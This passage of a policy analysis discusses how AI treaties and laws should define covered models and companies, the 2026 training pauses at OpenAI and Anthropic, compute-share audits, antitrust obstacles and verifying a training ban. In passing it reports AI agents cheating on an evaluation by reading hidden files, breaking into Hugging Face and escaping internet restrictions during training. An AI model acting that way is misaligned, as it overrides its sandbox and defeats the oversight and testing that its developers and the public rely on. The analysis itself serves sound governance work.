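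Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the treaty is meant to limit models' ability to do long projects, because a model that copies the answer has not done the work. But if the treaty is meant to limit hacking, a model that breaks into the hidden files has shown some of the ability the parties fear. The text should therefore specify the scoring method as well as the number of hours. It should also fix the test version and instructions, since METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

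The treaty also needs a rule for uncertain test results. Even if cheating counts as failure, Sol's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour limit. If the treaty exempted only models whose whole interval was below the limit, it would cover Sol under all three scoring methods. If it covered only models whose whole interval was above the limit, it would exclude Sol under both methods for which METR gives an interval. The first rule is safer, but it would cover many weak models until testers had enough long tasks to narrow the intervals.

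In the end METR relied on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It therefore judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which is separate from the cybersecurity threshold. This approach is sensible, but a government that disliked the result could easily dispute it.

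METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR cautions readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. An AI agreement that depends on outside testers should let them send their full results to the regulator without the developer's approval.

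### The case for regulating the developer

The simplest way to specify which companies a rule covers is to list them by name. The White House Accord of September 2026, for example, is a voluntary agreement with the six companies that signed it. A list is easy to apply, but it leaves out companies that its drafters overlooked or that are founded later, so laws usually describe the companies they cover instead of naming them.

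Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should mainly cover large developers, whichever models they build. Their sample text, which uses $1 billion as an illustrative threshold, covers anyone who spent more than that on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

They argue, in part, that rules for individual models do not cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or a company might quietly remove an internal safeguard. A company might also run hundreds of small models together, each too small to exceed a compute threshold.

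They compare AI companies to banks, which American law largely regulates as institutions. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug regulators can assess each product separately because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and would report big decisions separately between those reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based trigger to need fewer revisions, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

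A company trigger could have covered OpenAI during the 2026 training and testing incidents without a definition of "deploy". But the trigger determines only which companies the agreement covers. If their only duty were to publish a report at release, the agreement would still have left those incidents uncovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle on specific duties, which could range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

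California, New York and Illinois have adopted part of this approach. Their heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms both conditions for the Illinois law. In California, a developer that meets only the compute condition must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but does not need a safety framework.

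California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). New York's original law measured spending on compute instead of revenue, as Cooley explains.

### Developers that a company trigger can miss

A revenue condition is a poor test for new companies. A laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it sold anything. The state laws would impose only their lighter duties on it, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

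The venture capital firm a16z uses the same fact to argue for revenue tests. It says that small teams now build costly models, so a threshold based on training cost or compute will not separate small companies from large ones. This is a reasonable argument for sparing small businesses paperwork, though a16z has an interest because it invests in start-ups. The argument does not address the safety concern, since a model can be dangerous before its developer has customers.

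Revenue is also a poor measure of how much AI work a company does. *More on SB 53* points out that California counts the whole company's revenue. A carmaker with $10 billion in sales and one frontier model therefore counts as a large frontier developer, while a specialist AI company with $450 million in sales does not.

A company might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, using tests such as those for common control in banking law. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. The state laws combine the revenue of companies under common control, but an investor that supplies most of a laboratory's money without controlling it would not count as an affiliate.

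The affiliate clauses also add together affiliates' revenue but don't expressly add together their compute. Two subsidiaries that took turns training one model could argue that neither had used 10^26 operations itself. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group "acting in concert", which should cover the two together, but California's AI law has no such definition. A drafter could avoid this dispute by adding together compute, spending and revenue across all affiliates.

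Companies that modify other developers' models are harder to cover. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model. A company that spent $20 million training a published model to attack computer networks would be doing more than using, hosting or building on it, but its spending would be far below a $1 billion threshold and it might have little revenue.

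Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous developers behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer". If there were only a few such developers, a separate set of company rules might work. If there were many, governments might consider restricting who may possess powerful models, which would seriously reduce personal liberty, and would also spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

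This defence is convincing for an agreement meant to keep a government informed about the frontier, but much weaker for one meant to keep a particular weapon out of reach. If the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, as earlier estimates suggest, an ability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in two years.

Government laboratories are another omission. New York defines a person as an individual, a company or another "nongovernmental" body, and a May 2026 amendment to the Illinois bill did the same. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and the Empire AI consortium. Much of this is understandable in state law, because state legislatures have limited power over federal laboratories. In a treaty, the same definition would let a government move a forbidden project from a company to its defence ministry.

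If the treaty kept a revenue test, deleting "nongovernmental" would still leave out any military laboratories that sell nothing. A spending test could cover them, but military budgets are often secret. A treaty should therefore explicitly cover government laboratories and apply the same compute or capability trigger to them as to companies.

### Combining triggers

Each trigger depends on different information, so combining them can make up for some of their weaknesses.

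| Trigger | What it can catch early | What it misses | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large training runs, before they start | Small, efficient models and heavy use of inference | The developer; cloud companies can confirm some of it |
| Capability | Dangerous models of any size, if someone tests them during training | Unlisted or combined abilities, and those the tests fail to bring out | The developer and any testers it admits |
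| Company | Large developers before their next model, if the test uses planned spending | Small developers, and often government laboratories | The company, its accountants and sometimes tax authorities |
| Either/or | Anything that one of its conditions catches | Only what all its conditions miss | Evidence for any one condition is enough |
| Both/and | Little, because every condition must be met first | Anything that one of its conditions misses | The regulator needs evidence for every condition |

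The table uses the example of a new company that trains its first frontier model in 2028 and takes two years to build up its sales. It compares the state laws, which apply only if a company meets both of their conditions, with a rule that uses the same numbers but applies if a company meets either one.

| Year | Largest training run so far | Revenue in the preceding year | Over 10^26 and over $500 million? | Over 10^26 or over $500 million? |
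|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 × 10^25 | None | No | No |
| 2028 | 3 × 10^26 | $60 million | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 3 × 10^26 | $400 million | No | Yes |
| 2030 | 3 × 10^26 | $900 million | Yes | Yes |

With "and", the company could use its model for two years before the heaviest duties applied. With "or", those duties would apply as soon as the company passed the compute threshold. But the "or" rule would also cover a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales and no AI models. Each condition in an "either/or" trigger has to make sense on its own, so a drafter should replace total revenue with spending on AI development. If the company planned to spend $1.1 billion on AI development in 2027, Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would then cover it a year before the large training run.

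American bills have differed on whether a model must meet both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, or only one. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the original New York definition of a frontier model, which required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, though distilled models could qualify separately. An Illinois General Assembly bill required either 10^26 operations or a compute cost above $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 would cost $84 million, so the Illinois bill would cover it but the original New York definition would not.

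A cost condition joined by "and" also loosens the limit as computing gets cheaper. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price halves, it buys about 2.9 × 10^26, and the definition excludes every model trained with fewer operations than that. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added such a condition to California's SB 1047 to keep the bill from covering more and more ordinary models. The condition would have done that, but it would also have exempted increasingly powerful models.

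Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used. Whether an agreement joins such conditions with "and" or "or" should depend on the duty. Notifying a regulator or running basic tests costs little, so an agreement can require them of any developer that meets one condition. It can reserve costlier duties, such as yearly outside audits, for developers that meet two. Test results showing a dangerous ability should be enough to require safeguards, even if the developer's revenue is low, because low revenue does not make a model safer.

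## Writing a pause on one activity inside a company

A developer that doubts whether it can handle its next model safely can stop part of its work until it is more confident. OpenAI and Anthropic each did this twice in 2026. All four pauses were voluntary, and each company chose its own wording and decided when to resume.

### Four pauses in 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in. It suspended "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

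Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that the company had paused its use of higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a set of files and programs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's second pause came after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and, as quoted by Business Standard, paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

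Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the fourth pause on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

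| Pause | What the company stopped | What the wording left free | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and separately its largest planned run | Pre-training, evaluation, internal use, sales and smaller research runs | Over; the large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Other training environments, pre-training, internal use and sales | Lasted several weeks, by Anthropic's account |
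| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Work on weaker models, and inference without tools | OpenAI refers to it in the past tense but gives no restart date |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale research, post-training of existing models, internal use and sales | Continuing, and Anthropic may extend it in January |

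Under OpenAI's August wording, whether the pause covers a training run depends on what the run is for. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research model, and reinforcement learning on a research model is not obviously "deployment-focused". The hold on the largest run may have covered the most worrying research, but that was a separate decision about one run. A pause on reinforcement learning for any model above a stated capability would apply regardless of the company's plans for the model.

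"Higher-risk" has a similar weakness. Anthropic decides which environments belong in that group, so an environment that nobody suspects keeps running. Anthropic had believed that the environments in its own three incidents were cut off from the internet, so its staff might well have rated them as safe.

OpenAI's September wording is much wider, but it has two possible meanings. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have continued pre-training, which doesn't need tools. If it applies only to inference, all training of the most capable models had to stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, recalls that the company "paused training and evaluation of our most capable models", which favours the second meaning but leaves out inference altogether. It is also unclear whether "inference" included customers' use. A drafter can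 avoid the problem by giving each activity its own sentence:

- "The company shall not train the model."
- "The company shall not run the model with tools, for its own staff or for customers."
- "The company may evaluate the model only in an environment that an outside evaluator has approved."

The third sentence permits some evaluation because a company that stops all testing can't keep learning what is wrong with its model. OpenAI accepted that loss of information in September, along with what it calls "a real competitive cost".

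The pauses also had different conditions for ending. OpenAI's August pause had a fixed length. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI committed to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic's pause lasts at least six weeks, and longer if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. In both OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's, the company judges its own progress. A binding agreement would have to specify the required improvements and name someone other than the company to confirm them.

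### How much a pre-training delay slows a company

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as 12 weeks did then.

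But the company does not lose a full six weeks of progress if other work continues. In a note to his essay, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He does not give a percentage. If the continuing work sustained a quarter of the company's normal progress, the setback would be four and a half weeks, and if it sustained three-quarters, a week and a half.

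A laboratory can recover lost time in several ways. It can use the chips reserved for the large run to give existing models more reinforcement learning. Developers can also shift compute from pre-training to inference inside the training process, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains. Researchers can spend the six weeks on small experiments with data and model design, so that the January run starts with better methods than the November run would have. Engineers who were due to supervise the run can help with any of this.

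Anthropic has taken some steps in the opposite direction. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the delay does, because the engineers can no longer run the experiments that would make up the lost time. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could move the engineers back without breaking any promise.

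Outsiders cannot easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. It adds that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a pre-training run "for more than a month". The post takes this as a sign that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt sales.

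### Amodei's waiting period and his proposals for a law

Anthropic is also trying out a rule on internal use. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security work immediately. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

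During those 14 days, researchers can still work on capabilities with the previous model, so the company loses only the advantage the new model would have given them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

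Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Over six generations, that would add up to 360 to 540 days. The true delay would be shorter, because work with older models would continue during each wait.

Amodei's proposals have become more specific since September. The first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, published on 12 September, set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he used "pacing" to mean giving safety work time to catch up without halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

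The November essay proposes five principles for a federal law. It keeps the embedded evaluators and adds the waiting period. The other three principles deal with scope more directly:

- Companies would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
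- Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

This law would cover most of the activities that Anthropic's own delay does not restrict. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on the compute companies use to improve models, but he proposes no values for them, so nobody can yet tell which models the law would stop.

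He also wants existing liability law to apply in full. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." That would give some protection against gaps in a pause. If a pause covered only pre-training and a company's reinforcement learning then harmed someone, the victim could still sue the company for failing to take reasonable care.

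Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees with the direction of these proposals but thinks they would gain too little time. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. A slowdown of a year or two in the United States might fit within its lead, but a ten-year slowdown would require China to take part.

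Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has also proposed wording that would be harder to work around than a pause on pre-training. The simplest option in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities by any method, including the capabilities of internal models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend their compute on inference, so that a laboratory could not move chips from a delayed pre-training run to reinforcement learning. But inspectors would have to know what every large group of chips was doing.

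### Counting where the compute goes

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a method that would give inspectors this information. A company would reduce the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable and publish the figures, instead of stopping one activity.

The company would start by recording every job on its chips in a database. Each entry would give the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), the type of chip and the time. For research, the company would also record who owns the job, its code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For customers' requests, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the exchange is later used in training. For its own staff's use of a model, it would record any research jobs that the model launched.

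The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs count as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example because chips were broken or newly installed.

The last step is to publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give an example for a company that is not slowing down:

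| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development on capabilities | 64% |
| Customers' requests that feed into training | 2% |
| Other customers' requests | 19% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows, which cover capabilities work, total 66%. In their example of a company that is slowing down, capabilities work takes 20% and customers take 51%, leaving 29% for everything else. If the company has the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, the number used for capabilities work falls from 66,000 to 20,000.

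That fall of about 70% holds only while the company's total number of chips stays the same. If the company expanded to 330,000 chips, 20% would again be 66,000, and it would be doing as much capabilities work as before while reporting the lower share. An agreement using this method should therefore limit chip-hours as well as the percentage.

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute broadly, to include compute used for any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training itself, and any internal inference that supports these activities. Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes would count, because a model that catches more errors is also more useful.

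They acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give, and their own wording varies. They first count work with "any positive capabilities effects", but later put work with "minimal" effects in the other category. An experiment that helped capabilities slightly would therefore count under the first phrase but not the second. They consider the exact definition less important than preventing companies from getting large capability gains from compute they have put in the other category, but a contract or statute would still have to choose one phrase.

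Dean and Larsen think the worst errors would be capabilities work that a company files under another heading and work on outside compute that never enters the database. These could happen without anyone lying, since staff under pressure to meet a target tend to resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen would have each company state explicitly that it is doing neither. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might hide work from the executives.

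An outside auditor would verify the figures. Each report would explain how the company and auditor reached their estimate, list the discrepancies they could not resolve, and describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would pick these projects at random, weighted by compute, so a project using 10% of the compute outside that category would be ten times as likely to be picked on each draw as one using 1%. A large mislabelled project would be hard to hide, though many small ones might go unnoticed.

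Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional audit measures could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%. With an error of that size, auditors could still detect a failure to slow down from 66%, but they could not confirm a promised cut from 25% to 20%.

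They want false reports to have consequences. A company would first include the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in its financial disclosures or in reports under a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives and boards, who would be answerable for the figures, to then check their staff's work more carefully.

Dean and Larsen also consider using the same records to verify a delay before a new model is used internally, such as Anthropic's 14-day delay. Because the database records which model handled each internal request and which research jobs it launched, an auditor could look for capabilities work by the new model during the waiting period. A delay still lets a company do unlimited capabilities research with its older models, while a compute limit lets it use its newest model immediately, but on fewer chips. A delay is better suited to the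 worry that staff do not yet understand a new model. A compute limit does more to slow the laboratory as a whole, and an agreement could use both.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI proposed common standards with a different kind of limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI has found harder as its models have improved. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

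Unlike a pause on pre-training, the proposal would apply however a company made its model more capable. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces it to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements required at each threshold.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2.

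Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, one in 2^2600. If the first model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(2600/1300), or 4. If the second divides it into 1,000 longer tokens, its perplexity is 2^(2600/1000), or about 6.1. The second model looks much weaker, although both predicted the passage equally well. An agreement could correct for this by measuring prediction error per character and testing every model on the same text. That text would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

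A more serious problem is that perplexity does not show the gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts this too, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code. A company that had reached a perplexity threshold could keep improving its model's reasoning through post-training and more compute at inference, as it could under a limit on pre-training compute, so the "other evaluations" would have to detect those gains.

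The comparison with people also needs to specify whether those people use AI tools. OpenAI would let the limits rise as human capabilities grow. If the test compared a model with people who use AI tools, each better model would make those people more capable and so raise its own limit. Comparing it with people working unaided would avoid this. The limit also applies only to a model's capability, so it would not restrict how many copies a company runs at once.

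OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the standards or what role governments would have. Amodei's proposals are clearer on both points. He asks Congress for a law and for regulators with the power to stop training.

### Why antitrust law favours narrow agreements

OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The companies could solve this by agreeing to pause together, but US antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own has made no such agreement. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to delay their next models, customers or the Justice Department could accuse them of agreeing to restrict supply, which courts usually treat as illegal whatever the companies' reasons.

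A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that a short pause to fix a shared security problem is different, and a court might agree, but their lawyers could not promise that it would. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He did not name antitrust law in that sentence, though it is the most likely obstacle.

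Companies therefore have reason to keep joint commitments narrow. Common standards for protecting weights or reporting incidents are easier to defend than a joint limit on training, because each company still decides how much to build and when to sell it. If companies privately told one another when their next training runs would start, a court could treat this as evidence of a secret agreement. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures is safer because customers and regulators can see them too. As a result, joint commitments tend to cover safeguards but not the pace of development, which is what a pause is meant to change.

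Competing companies can jointly ask the government to act, since the courts protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. Fortune (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

However, informal government approval is not enough to protect a joint pause from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their joint scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. By the same reasoning, companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House and then agreed among themselves to limit training could not safely rely on the president's approval.

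A law can give them that protection in two ways. Congress can require the pause, so that each company is obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and a law could make that pause compulsory. Congress can also exempt a voluntary agreement from antitrust claims, as the Defense Production Act does for some government-sponsored agreements.

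If an antitrust exemption allowed companies to coordinate only on pre-training, they would risk a lawsuit by extending their pause to reinforcement learning or internal use, even if all of them wanted to. A drafter who wants a wide pause should list each of those activities in the exemption, along with the information sharing that companies need to check on one another.

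## Checking compliance, and checking what the agreement does not cover

A laboratory can show fairly easily that a declared training run stayed under a limit. Inspectors can read the code, count the chips and the hours they ran, and repeat part of the work to see whether the results match. It is much harder to show that nobody in the country carried out an undeclared run, because that requires some account of every large group of chips, including those in military data centres that foreign inspectors may not enter. As Barnett points out, even an honest government has this problem, because it has to convince its rivals.

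Inspectors with a complete account of training would still learn little from it about other dangers. An inspector could have known the exact compute total of every OpenAI training run in July 2026 without learning that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### What a ban on large training runs needs

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty for governments that do not trust one another, so much of it concerns checking compliance. Its training rules depend on the size of the training run.

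| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The government reports the run in advance, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The treaty sets a lower limit for older models because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The weights of many of these models are public, and no treaty can recall them. Without a separate limit, a developer could take one of them and add almost 10^24 FLOP of new training. The treaty lets people keep using the old models, but the lower limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

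By monitoring the middle band, inspectors can judge whether the ban's compute limit is still at the right level. If a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP performs as well as a 10^24 FLOP model did a year earlier, the limit has become too high. Inspectors also check that training runs in this band use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method is a sign that someone has been doing forbidden research.

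The ban also depends on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in 12 days. Governments would therefore have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. They would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Without the registers, inspectors could check only the sites that each government chose to show them.

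The 16-chip figure is a compromise. Someone could still use a smaller, unregistered cluster for an undeclared run in the middle band, and inspectors might never detect the breach. But a lower figure would mean searching for even smaller clusters. While data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, Scher and colleagues think clusters with fewer than 100 may already be quite difficult to find.

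A register soon goes out of date unless inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Tracking looks feasible for now because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The treaty would halt production at any plant where inspectors could not track the chips.

Owners of registered chips could keep running existing models on them, so inspectors would need to distinguish this from training new models. If inspectors could not tell the difference, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Owners as well as inspectors would therefore benefit from good monitoring.

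The research restrictions are the most controversial part of the treaty. Scher and colleagues call them unfortunate but necessary, because the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. To keep the same assurance without them, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years, and would soon be monitoring home computers. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but not work on uses such as medical diagnosis. That distinction will be hard to enforce, since a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one.

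Satellites and electricity meters reveal little about research, so under the treaty American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some high-risk organisations. This is manageable at the top of the field because the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

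The treaty's provision for suspected cheating may be its weakest. A government could request a challenge inspection of any suspicious site and get access within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus. At first the council would have two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which these inspections are modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes against it. Scher and colleagues would also have both countries run their own intelligence operations, which reduces the damage from a veto, but a drafter would do better to copy the convention's voting rule.

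### Methods for checking chips and people

Much of the technology for checking such a treaty is not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that most of the approaches they examined needed years of research, but that inspectors with physical access can often do without them. For example, a chip that securely reported its own location would be convenient, but an inspector can establish much the same thing now by counting the chips in a building and installing cameras, if the government allows access.

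Counting chips does not show how they are used, so the operator can also keep a record of every job and try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At the speed used above, a site with 1,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. If the operator can account for 70% of that, the remainder is about 7.7 × 10^23, too little to break the 10^24 ban. After 60 days the unexplained total is about 1.5 × 10^24, which is enough. Inspectors therefore have to track unexplained compute over the whole period that a run might last, because a run could exceed the limit even if each month's unexplained total is below it.

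The records might also be false. Scher and Thiergart, drawing on work by Baker and colleagues, suggest that inspectors repeat a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. Dean and Larsen's audit of compute shares uses similar records inside a single company. Under an agreement between rival governments, inspectors would have to repeat the jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

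Cloud companies already hold part of this information in their billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey Ansari published in April 2026, rates such records as usable today, though each company's records cover only its own customers. Electricity use can also reveal a large computing site, but on its own it cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling.

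Software can combine several such signals to guess whether a job is training. The survey cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if forbidden training were rare. Suppose ten of a site's 1,000 jobs are forbidden training and the classifier misjudges 5% of each kind. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and also flag about 50 permitted ones. Inspectors would need some other way to investigate these roughly 60 alarms. No one has systematically tested these classifiers on operators who are trying to mislead them.

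Scher and Thiergart see more promise in a physical restriction. With current methods, chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips, and only a slow connection to anything outside it. The group could still answer customers' questions but could not usefully join a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see code. The restriction would need revision if training methods changed.

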